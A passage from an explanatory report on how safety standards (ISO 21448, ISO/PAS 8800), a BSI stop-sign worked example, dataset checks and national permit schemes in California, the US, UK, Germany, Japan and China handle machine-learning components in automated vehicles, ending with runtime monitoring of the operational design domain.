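The maker also has to decide when to stop searching. ISO 21448 separates the acceptance criterion, which expresses how much risk is tolerable, from the validation target, which is the test result that supports a claim to have met the criterion. A criterion might be one accident in a given number of kilometres, taken from traffic statistics, or a physical comparison. In ISO's example, an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system must disturb the car no more than a gust of wind, which drivers are known to handle. A validation target might be a set number of hours of driving without dangerous behaviour.

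An annex to the 2019 edition applies this to automatic emergency braking, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Engineers estimate from field data how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, require a lower probability for the hazard the system introduces, and calculate how many kilometres of data they need.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two concepts are separate. Suppose the maker will accept one collision caused by false braking in 100 million kilometres, and that one false braking in 50 leads to a collision. The system may then brake falsely once in 2 million kilometres. The formula for failure-free driving requires about 6 million kilometres without a false braking to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Showing the collision rate directly would take 300 million. The saving depends on the one-in-50 figure. If dense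 traffic makes it one in five, the required distance rises to 60 million kilometres.

This works less well for missed detections. Everyone in the car notices when it brakes for nothing, but a car that overlooks a pedestrian on the pavement carries on normally and leaves no sign of the mistake. To count such misses, the maker has to compare the detector's output with another sensor's output or with labels people add afterwards.

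ISO 21448 contains relatively little about machine learning. Its introduction lists poor perception, sensitivity to changes in the sensor input and unexpected decisions as causes of danger relevant to learned functions. The 2021 draft has a six-page annex on machine learning, which is informative, meaning it offers guidance without adding requirements. The 2019 edition had a similar annex on off-line training, which is training that finishes before the software goes into the car.

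### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published a much longer treatment, *Safety and artificial intelligence*, as ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. ISO (2024) explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on process or product, so the specification sets out principles for building a separate safety argument for each project.

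ISO/PAS 8800 has a wider scope than ISO 21448 in one respect, because it covers any safety-related use of AI in a production vehicle, even where the system does not have to interpret its surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the standard to software that estimates a battery's charge, and explains that the trained model and the AI system around it fall under ISO/PAS 8800 while the other parts stay under ISO 26262.

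Engineers start with the safety requirements they have already derived for the vehicle and assigned to the AI system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they refine these into requirements that a learned component can meet, using a definition of its possible inputs, the results of safety analysis and any weaknesses found in use. They also identify the properties the component needs, such as robustness, which means that small changes in the input do not greatly change the output, and generalisation, which means that the network performs well on inputs it did not see in training.

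Data have their own life cycle, from requirements through collection and checking to maintenance. The maker must analyse how gaps in a dataset could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and keep each data requirement traceable to the safety requirement it serves. For a neural network, this partly replaces the chain from requirement to line of code that ISO 26262 relies on.

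The next step is to choose an architecture and justify it. The August 2024 draft (ISO, 2024) lists redundancy, ways of dealing with inputs unlike the training data, and calibration, which means adjusting a network's confidence scores to match how often it is right. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* had suggested running two pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement as a warning. This would catch many errors, but if neither training set contained wheelchairs, both detectors might miss a person in a wheelchair, and there would be no warning.

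Verification has to provide evidence that the AI system meets its requirements and confidence that it has no unintended functions. The second is much harder because testers can only look for behaviour that somebody thought of. The maker then assembles the evidence into an assurance argument, a form of safety case, and has to re-evaluate it periodically with data from vehicles on the road.

The weakest step is the first, in which engineers derive error rates for the AI component from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done, and that no one has yet done it for Level 3 systems. The objection is strong because hazard and risk analysis are explicitly outside the specification, so a maker could follow all of it and still end up with thorough evidence for an error rate that has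 no sound connection to injuries.

The standards also cover some technologies less fully than others. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive standard on machine-learning risks but concludes that existing standards together do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined large language models in vehicles and found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what people intend.

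ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the design and validation of a whole vehicle with an automated driving system, which is where the missing breakdown of risk would have to come from. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) described the draft as guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles that starts from top-level safety goals. One of the annexes to ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a report on AI in safety functions for any industry. It classifies AI by how it is used and by how far existing standards can show that it is safe. Class I contains technology for which existing standards are enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 gives ISO 26262 as the automotive equivalent of those standards. The report also covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, which can avoid the difficulty of showing that the AI itself is safe.

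### A stop-sign detector, worked through

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example in January 2025. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a network that finds road signs in camera images through one pass of the process. It starts with an analysis of the whole vehicle, which determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins then gives the network three requirements:

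- It must detect stop signs on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- It must avoid false detections with a probability above 99 per cent per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The difficulty with ISO/PAS 8800 is clearest when misses per 1,000 miles are converted to a percentage of frames. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera taking ten pictures a second records about 60 frames of each stop sign. A network that missed three scattered frames of every sign would meet the 95 per cent requirement and be safe. A network that detected 19 signs in every frame and missed the twentieth completely would have the same percentage, but its car would drive through one stop sign in 20.

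The second requirement has a similar problem. At ten frames a second, a 1 per cent rate of false detections produces one every ten seconds, or about 12,000 in 1,000 miles at 30 miles per hour. The car is usable only if later software discards isolated detections, and the safety of the whole system depends on how well it does so. Hawkins assigns this job to the decision software and leaves the system architect to specify how many frames it needs.

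Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one measure, mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a network finds signs, avoids false alarms and draws its rectangles in the right place. The network must score at least 0.90. mAP compares rectangles in the image, but the third requirement is in metres on the road, so Hawkins asks the maker to show that a rectangle failing the overlap test also fails the distance requirement. This is backwards, because the maker needs to know that a sign placed more than 1.2 metres out will always fail the overlap test. If a sign is 14 pixels wide at 80 metres and the network draws it 13 pixels wide, the rectangles still overlap almost completely, but a distance estimated from the drawn width would be wrong by about 6 metres.

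The network must reach the same score in different conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. A data requirement calls for samples of every viable combination. If all were viable, there would be 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The example's dataset has 43 classes of sign, so one image of each class in every combination would take 74,304 images. The dataset has about 52,000 and lacks heavy rain, which Hawkins adds with synthetic images.

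The images come from German roads, although the car is for British ones. The maker removes any signs that do not exist in Britain, but this does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. It also does not change the side of the road on which most signs stand, a pattern that a network can learn from its training data. Checking the images against Hawkins's requirement that they be representative of the vehicle's camera, including where it is mounted, would not reveal this either.

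People who did not develop the network assemble a separate verification dataset, with extra images of the most extreme conditions and of combinations that human drivers find hard. The chosen network maintains its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins considers fog particularly challenging for this camera and wants the network to perform no worse in it than a competent human driver. The haze test includes no human drivers, so it cannot show whether the network meets that standard. Hawkins suggests that if the network fails in thick fog, the maker could renegotiate the requirement so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog.

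The example may not cover every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, but it turns general clauses into numbers that an assessor can challenge. In a real application, an approval authority would want to see the calculation that links the 95 per cent to the permitted misses.

### Judging a dataset

Datasets now do much of what written specifications used to do, so assessors need ways to judge their quality. One basic check is whether the test data are separate from the training data. If the same street appears in both, a network can score well by remembering it. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, report that two widely used public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, often include the same places in their training and test data. When researchers split the data by location, systems that draw maps from sensor data scored significantly lower.

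How often each situation should appear in the data depends on what the data are for. Hawkins wants equal numbers of every sign for training, so that the network learns the rare ones, and additional difficult cases for verification. A maker who wants to estimate how often the car will err on real roads needs data in the proportions found there. Suppose a network misses 1 per cent of signs in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog, and fog makes up 1 per cent of driving. It will miss about 1.2 per cent of signs on the road, but 10.5 per cent on a test set that is half fog. Both figures are correct, so an authority needs to know what mix of conditions a figure is based on.

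Researchers at the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British developer of driving AI, have tried to standardise such judgements. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes their framework, OASISS, which they presented to GRVA. The first step checks whether the datasets are complete. If a system is not designed for snow but will operate in London, where it occasionally snows, the datasets should still include snow. The second step checks whether situations appear in the datasets about as often as they do where the system will be deployed, for example whether the data match the pattern of rainfall over time. In the third, the developer can argue that the system is safe despite the gaps.

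The London example improves on a check that stops at the edge of the operational design domain, because snow can start while the car is on the road. But completeness is always measured against a list, and a list of weather, road types and traffic would show no gap if wheelchairs were missing from both the list and the data. The framework also measures what is in the data, and a network can fail to learn something its training set contains. The third step depends on the authority's judgement of the developer's reasons. Wayve would itself be subject to assessments of this kind, which is a reason for others to test the framework before an authority relies on it.

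### Unknown hazards can be measured but not listed

No dataset or checklist can list the hazardous scenarios that nobody knows about, which ISO 21448 calls Area 3. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, the standard accepts that some situations will have no training data and provides a method for reducing their number and effects. The maker has to evaluate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios, for instance by long drives on public roads, before recommending release.

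Random driving can show the total rate of unknown hazards, but it reveals much less about how many kinds there are, which determines whether repairing them helps. Suppose two systems each run into one previously unknown hazard per million kilometres. The first system's hazards are of ten fairly common kinds, while the second's are of 10,000 kinds, each extremely rare. The maker drives both for 10 million kilometres and repairs every kind of hazard that turns up.

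| | 10 kinds of hazard | 10,000 kinds of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | One per 10 million km | One per 10 billion km |
| Expected incidents in the test | 10 | 10 |
| Expected number of kinds found | About 6 | About 10 |
| Incidents per million km after repairs | 0.37 | 0.999 |

The two systems have similar test results, but the repairs remove almost two-thirds of the risk in the first and practically none in the second. The maker can tell them apart by checking whether the same kinds of incident recur. The share of incidents that are the only one of their kind is an estimate of how much of the risk remains after the repairs, a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. If every incident in the test is of a new kind, repairing them one at a time removes little of the risk.

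An authority could reasonably ask for this figure, but it is valid only if the test driving resembles later use, somebody recognises each dangerous event, and the repairs create no new hazards. The last condition is hard to guarantee when the repair means retraining a network.

### Voluntary standards and an unfinished UN document

None of these ISO documents is law. Their "shall" requirements bind only a company that claims conformity or has promised it in a contract. The table separates them from the texts that have legal force.

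| Document | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Faults in vehicle electronics | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Hazards without a fault | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI components in road vehicles | Voluntary |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Whole vehicles with an ADS | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | AI in safety functions, all industries | Voluntary report |
| UN Regulation 185 | ADS | Binding where a government applies it, once in force |
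| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | ADS in fully automated vehicles | Binding in the EU |
| Chinese national standard of 2026 | ADS | Mandatory in China |

The EU's AI Act is also binding, but Article 2 exempts vehicles under EU type-approval law from nearly all of the Act's duties for high-risk uses. The Commission must instead take those duties into account when it writes vehicle rules. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* nevertheless counts automated driving among the high-risk uses to which the duties apply.

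An official who has to judge a maker's evidence about a neural network therefore has binding rules that set the aim, voluntary standards that describe methods, and little advice on what counts as enough evidence. Britain and Germany made this point at the World Forum in March 2025 when they proposed an expert group on AI. Approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes", according to the summary of the proposal in UNECE's *AI* (2025). The two countries also doubted that general AI laws would suit the car industry. The Forum set up the group after the EU insisted that the group's work should not prejudge whether binding rules were needed.

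The group's task became more modest over the following year. It had set out to write best-practice guidance, but its revised terms of reference, adopted in March 2026, call for a reference document with guiding questions and answers. The European Commission's representative asked whether this would still meet the needs of several governments. Sweden's delegate supported the change but said that someone would eventually have to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess AI.

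The draft of May 2026, as UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, arranges the risks along the life cycle of an AI system:

| Stage | Examples of risks |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Poor documentation, weak governance |
| Specification | A wrong definition of the intended use |
| Model and training | Black-box behaviour, lack of robustness |
| Data | Poisoning (tampering with the training data), distribution shift (data that differ from conditions on the road) |
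| Verification and validation | Too little test coverage |
| Operation | Concept drift (the world changes after training), limited detection of failures |

The draft matches each risk with illustrative practices from standards, research and regulations. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that the negotiations over the list included an April catalogue of 23 risks and a proposal from carmakers and suppliers for 14. Britain added six about organisations, including a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it. Such a list helps an official know what to ask about, but it doesn't set a minimum for test coverage, which the stop-sign example also leaves to the maker.

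In June 2026 the group reported in UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* that its draft was not finished, and the World Forum extended the group's mandate by a year. The formal document is due for the Forum's June 2027 session. By July the group's chairs had proposed reorganising the draft because of structural shortcomings, and a reworked version followed at the end of August, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Working documents must arrive 12 weeks before the session, so the group has until about the end of March to settle the text. UN Regulation 185 should take effect in January, and authorities may receive the first applications under it before the reference document exists.

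## Limits on where and how a system may drive: national permits

Authorities often limit the hazards a learned system can meet, because no maker can list them all. They allow it to drive only on certain roads, below a certain speed or in certain weather, and widen the permission later. Engineers call the conditions a system is built for its operational design domain, and a permit makes those conditions legally binding.

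The stop-sign network in the British Standards Institution's example illustrates how a boundary can reduce the combinations of conditions a network faces. Its scales for rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs produce 1,728 combinations. If the car could use the network only in dry, clear daylight, rain, fog and ambient light would have one level each, leaving 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. The scales for glare, obscured signs and damaged signs would keep all their levels because an operator cannot rule out those conditions before a trip, as they can darkness. For example, a branch may be hanging in front of a sign on the route.

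Authorities use several kinds of limit, often together:

| Limit | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 60 km/h in the first version of UN Regulation 157 | Shortens stopping distances and makes crashes less severe |
| Road type | Motorways closed to pedestrians and cyclists | Removes junctions, oncoming traffic and most people on foot |
| Weather and time | No service at night or in thick fog | Removes conditions in which sensors work poorly |
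| Area | Approved operating areas in Germany | Lets the maker map and test the actual streets |
| Fleet size | 2,500 cars a year under a US exemption | Limits the total harm from an undiscovered fault |
| Person on board | The first stage of testing in California | Gives someone the chance to correct the system's mistakes |

Limiting fleet size reduces the number of people hurt before anyone finds a hidden fault, but it does not make any single trip safer. It also delays the discovery, because rare events seldom happen in a small fleet. If a fault causes one serious crash in 10 million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 100 cars would have such a crash about once every two years, and 2,500 cars would have about 12 a year.

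### From 60 to 130 km/h

The UN rules on automated lane keeping are a clear example of a limit that governments loosened in steps. Regulation 157 took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. It allowed a car to drive itself at up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic (Plaut, 2022). In practice, this limited such systems to motorway traffic jams.

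In September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The World Forum extended the regulation to lorries and buses in November 2021 and adopted the higher speed and automated lane changes in June 2022. Rocking Robots reported that the June 2022 change applied from January 2023 in countries that chose to adopt it.

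Using the regulation's figures for a cut-in, a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 29 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 121 metres from 130 km/h. At the higher speed, the system therefore has to recognise a stationary car from about four times as far away, where the car covers about one-seventeenth as many pixels in the same camera's image. A network's test results at 29 metres are weak evidence of what it can do at 121 metres, so the higher limit is close to a new task for a learned component.

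Governments raised the limit because they were satisfied with the requirements they had added, and hardly at all because of a record of safe driving at 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a group led by Britain worked through lane changes above 60 km/h, swerving across lane markings to avoid a crash, data recording and the test provisions before governments agreed to the change. The UN's announcement referred to experience in various countries, but Mercedes-Benz, the first maker with an approval under the regulation, had started selling its system in May 2022, about five weeks before the vote.

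Manufacturers have moved more slowly than the law. Mercedes-Benz did not get German approval for 95 km/h until December 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), the World Forum has since tightened one part of the wider permission, limiting ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

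### California's stages

California has the most detailed permit scheme in the United States. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a full revision of the scheme on 28 April 2026. A maker must test with a driver in the vehicle, then without one, before it may apply to offer the vehicle commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum distance for each testing stage as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The state had previously barred heavy autonomous vehicles from its roads.

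These distances are too short to prove safety statistically. By the formula for failure-free driving, 100,000 miles without an injury crash would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 30 per million miles, about eight times the human benchmark that Waymo uses. The million miles required for a lorry would lower that bound to 3 per million. The miles are more useful for checking that the system has been tested in the conditions it will work in, since the maker has to drive them throughout the intended domain.

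The application must also include a safety case and test data. For a Level 4 car, these data cover miles driven, collisions, hard braking and every time the car stopped in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away. The maker must certify that the car is designed so that it cannot drive itself outside its declared domain, and describe what the car does when conditions change during a trip. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied from the testing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not define this term. Robotaxi companies also need permits from the California Public Utilities Commission.

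Under California DMV's deployment rules, a permit holder has to apply again before making any of seven changes, including a new type of road, a new area, different hours and a top speed raised by more than 15 miles per hour. A light vehicle then needs another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case.

The DMV could already suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023. The new rules also let it reduce the fleet size, operating area or hours, prohibit driving in some weather, or require a test driver in the car again. It normally gives 30 days' notice of a suspension, but can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard or if the cars are subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. Fire and police officials can also restrict the operating area for a few hours. When they send a message marking an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars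 to leave or avoid it.

California is unusual in mentioning learned software. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to demonstrate "artificial intelligence safety" in accordance with relevant standards and best practices. An applicant could reasonably point to ISO/PAS 8800. But the rules set no criterion for meeting this requirement, and none of the 14 core elements listed in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* is about training data or the behaviour of a trained model. A company needs approval to extend its service into the night, but the list of seven changes that need approval does not include replacing the network that detects pedestrians.

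### The US federal position

Federal law has no equivalent of these stages. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) explains that the federal standards prescribe performance and leave the design to the maker. They cover brakes, lamps and crash protection, but not how well software drives. A maker can therefore put an automated driving system into a car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, certify the car against the usual standards and sell it without NHTSA's approval. State law then determines whether the car may drive itself. California reviews evidence in advance, while Texas, which began requiring a state authorisation in 2026, relies largely on the operator's declarations.

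A car without a steering wheel or pedals cannot meet some of the standards, so its maker needs an exemption. NHTSA grants one kind for research and demonstrations, which does not allow operators to charge for rides. From 2016 to 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported vehicles this way for 295 projects in 31 states, according to a letter it sent to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Commercial use requires an exemption under Part 555 of the federal rules. To grant one, NHTSA generally has to find that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

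Zoox obtained the first commercial exemption for a purpose-built robotaxi. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and exempts them from parts of eight safety standards, including those on wipers, mirrors, brakes and glass. Under a condition of enhanced oversight, NHTSA issues operational authorisations, which it says "may update and expand as Zoox's ADS technology matures". According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, the maker starts commercial service under an initial authorisation and later asks for changes to it. Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox still had to satisfy regulators in Nevada and California before charging for rides.

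NHTSA has created a federal permit granted in stages, but only for cars with unusual physical designs. If one of two companies using the same neural network in the same city removed the steering wheel from its cars, only that company would need federal authorisation to operate.

That leverage may not last. By the end of July 2026, NHTSA had proposed changes to five standards to accommodate cars that no human will ever drive, and announced plans to change others. Its June proposal on brakes would drop the requirement for a pedal but keep the one for stopping distance. According to Covington (2026), the agency treats whether the system brakes at the right moment as a separate question. On the day it published that proposal, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, partly because few companies were likely to join. AV STEP was a voluntary national oversight programme proposed by the previous administration. In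 *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the standards are updated. If so, the conditions attached to those exemptions would also disappear.

NHTSA intends to fill the gap with the first federal standards for driving behavior. It wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). That timetable is tight, because a $5 million consortium that will gather data for the standards was announced in July 2026 and will run for three years, until about six months after the term ends.

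These plans also affect what the United States does with the UN rules. It cannot apply Regulation 185, which belongs to the 1958 Agreement, but its delegation supported the global technical regulation in June 2026. Covington counted more than 60 comments on the draft and found them generally favourable. NHTSA welcomed the vote but did not announce a plan for the rulemaking that adoption would require.

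Adopting the whole global regulation would conflict with the US requirement for objective standards, under which Morrison says a manufacturer should "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". NHTSA could require manufacturers to hold a safety case and certify that it is valid, and could inspect the case after a crash, but it would still need an objective test of validity. It could more easily adopt parts of the regulation, such as its scenarios or monitoring duties.

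### Britain's authorisation and its pilots

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the system may drive, and names a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. A service with no responsible person in the car also needs a licensed operator. The secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

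Little of this framework was ready in 2026. In July, Gardner (2026), writing for the law firm Shoosmiths, listed secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring as still to come. The government aims to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The government is using a separate part of the Act for its pilots, which covers permits for automated passenger services. In June 2025 it announced that it would bring these permits forward to spring 2026. A permit sets aside the taxi, private-hire and bus laws that assume a driver. It lasts at most five years and can cover a trial. For a taxi-like service, the local licensing authority (Transport for London in the capital) must consent, and the government must consult affected traffic authorities and emergency services. A commercial driverless pilot in 2026 would not show that the vehicle could pass the Act's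 full test.

The Act itself sets no specific requirement for learned components under either route. The vehicle is judged on how it drives, against safety principles that the government must publish.

### Germany, Japan and the approval of places

Germany and Japan each require one approval for the vehicle and another for the place where it operates. Under the German act of 2021, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the operating area. The vehicle must be able to drive within that area without a human driver, obey traffic law and bring itself to a safe stop. A technical supervisor outside the vehicle must be able to switch it off or authorise a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes.

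The approved area can be very small. In November 2022 the KBA approved a driverless parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for a single car park at Stuttgart airport, where sensors in the building guide the cars. The cars move slowly, the layout is fixed and the operator controls the lighting, so engineers could specify in advance many conditions that vary on a street. The approval is therefore little help to an authority deciding whether to allow driverless cars on the road outside.

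Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023. The transport ministry approves the vehicle and sets the conditions in which it may drive itself. The prefectural public safety commission, which also oversees the police, then consults the municipality and decides whether to permit the operator's plan. The commission can suspend or cancel the operator's permission.

The first service opened in May 2023 in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture. Small electric carts follow a wire buried in a two-kilometre path, at no more than 12 km/h, and may not run at night or in heavy rain, snow or thick fog. Few public services have a narrower domain, but in October 2023 one of the carts hit a bicycle that someone had left beside the path. Investigators traced the collision to camera software that had not been trained on enough images of bicycles without riders. Nobody was hurt, and the service resumed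 in March 2024 after the developers improved the software.

The conditions at Eiheiji covered the route, speed and weather, but not the content of the training images, which turned out to have caused the collision.

### China's Level 3 permits

China's central government opened a pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles in November 2023, run by the industry ministry, the police ministry and two others. Carmakers apply jointly with the companies that will use the cars. The industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025. It allowed a Changan car to drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on named roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox car at up to 80 km/h on named roads in Beijing. Designated transport companies operate the cars, so the permits limit who may use the system as well as where.

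The published limits cover roads, speeds and users, and leave the training of the software to the permit assessment. The ministry is also replacing individually negotiated conditions with general rules. Before releasing the mandatory standard of August 2026, it said such standards would cover both Level 3 and Level 4 and strengthen user-training requirements to prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

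The schemes differ most in who has to be convinced, and of what:

| Scheme | Who decides | Main evidence | Power to withdraw | What the rules examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV, plus the utilities commission for robotaxis | Test miles and a safety case | Restrict, suspend or revoke, immediately if necessary | Behaviour, with an undefined duty on AI safety |
| US federal | The maker, or NHTSA for an exemption | Self-certification, or proof of equal overall safety | Recall, or change the terms of an exemption | Vehicle equipment |
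| UK | Transport secretary, with local consent for taxi-like pilots | Ability to drive safely and legally | Vary, suspend or withdraw | Behaviour |
| Germany | KBA for the vehicle, state authority for the area | Maker's documents and tests, suitability of the area | Revoke either approval | Behaviour and human supervision |
| Japan | Transport ministry for the vehicle, public safety commission for the service | Vehicle assessment and an operating plan | Suspend or cancel | Behaviour under fixed conditions |
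| China, Level 3 pilot | Industry ministry with three others | Assessment of the maker, vehicle and user | Suspend or end participation | Behaviour and the maker's safety processes |

### Whether a narrow domain makes a learned system certifiable

Approving a learned system for a narrow domain makes sense if four premises hold:

1. A narrow domain contains far fewer kinds of situation than the whole road network.
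2. The maker can therefore collect training and test data that cover nearly all of them, in roughly the proportions the vehicle will meet.
3. A network that performs well on those data will perform about as well in later driving of the same kind.
4. The vehicle drives itself only inside the domain.

If the premises hold, the test results are good evidence for every place the vehicle may go, and nobody needs a complete definition of a pedestrian. The third premise is reasonable for average performance as long as the domain stays the same. Streets change, so California requires companies to certify that they have a process for keeping their maps up to date. The fourth premise depends on the vehicle detecting that it has left the domain.

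The main objection is to the first two. A boundary removes whole conditions, such as night or snow, but unusual events also happen in daylight on permitted streets. If these events resemble the earlier example of 10,000 very rare kinds of hazard, a maker would probably finish California's 100,000 test miles without meeting one. Confining the cars to a tenth of the city might not help at all, because a burst water main or a street party can happen in any district. Confining the cars to motorways would remove many kinds of hazard, but the higher speed would make the rest more dangerous.

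Waymo has had several recent failures of this type. Claims Journal reported that the company recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. One drove into flood water in Texas in April 2026, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported malfunctions in the city during a power cut and traffic jams on the Fourth of July.

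A car that fails in flood water or a construction zone has either left its domain without noticing or failed inside it, and in both cases the domain's boundary did not prevent the failure. School buses are even harder to explain as rare events, since they use ordinary streets every school day. A domain can be small enough to test thoroughly and still contain something that the network has learned badly.

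At low speed on a quiet street, a vehicle may not need to understand an unusual event if it can recognise that something is wrong and stop. This one general skill replaces many separate ones. On a freeway, or in front of a fire engine, stopping can be dangerous. NHTSA's head has called on companies to fix cars that get in the way of emergency crews.

The argument for certification is therefore stronger where the boundary makes mistakes less harmful than where it is supposed to make them less likely. The cart at Eiheiji failed to detect a bicycle on a path two kilometres long, but it was travelling at no more than 12 km/h. A car on a motorway at 130 km/h has about 117 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. An authority can calculate that difference without knowing anything about the network, but it has to rely on the maker's word or a sample of tests to judge how many hazards remain.

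Restriction also lets the authority or the company respond to a failure without taking every car off the road. Waymo stopped driving on freeways only after its cars had failed by driving through construction zones, and it kept its service on city streets.

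## Monitoring the system and the driver while the vehicle moves

A permit that limits a car to motorways in dry weather protects people only if the car can detect rain and the end of the motorway. A runtime monitor is a mechanism that checks something during a trip and can trigger a safe response. Monitoring covers four jobs, and a car can do one well without doing the others at all.

| What the monitor checks | What UN rules require | What they leave to guidance or the maker |
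|---|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle is inside its domain | A response when an ADS reaches its limits; for DCAS, an attempt to detect them | How to detect the limits |
| Whether the learned component can handle its input | Detection of failures, with no specific duty for networks | Whether to have such a monitor |
| Whether the planned path is safe | Safe distances and, for DCAS, a separate emergency braking function | Whether to have a rule-based supervisor |
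| Whether the driver is attentive or available | Warnings, then a stop if nobody responds | How to deal with a driver whose mind is elsewhere |

### Detecting the edge of the domain

A geographical boundary is the easiest to check, because software can compare the car's position with a map. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* works through the requirements for a learned detector that does this. It may make no more than one false classification per ten hours of driving. It must also track slow drift between the estimated position and the map, because a sensor that gradually slips out of alignment could pass every individual check.

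A detector that ran ten times a second would make 360,000 checks in ten hours and could get only one of them wrong. That is a strict limit for a network, but if the 8,000 or so robotaxis in China and the United States each drove ten hours a day, they would still produce about 8,000 false classifications daily, and a needless stop in traffic is itself a hazard. The maker can require several readings in a row before the car reacts, but the car then also reacts later to a real exit. Uber made a similar trade-off in the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms.

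UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets no threshold for rain or fog, but it requires the maker to have strategies, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver, for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes the same idea, in which monitoring the domain triggers a reduced driving mode before performance becomes unsafe. UN Regulation 185 will require an ADS to manage the boundaries of its domain safely and to stop where necessary. Consumer Reports (2026) noted the same requirement in the parallel global text.

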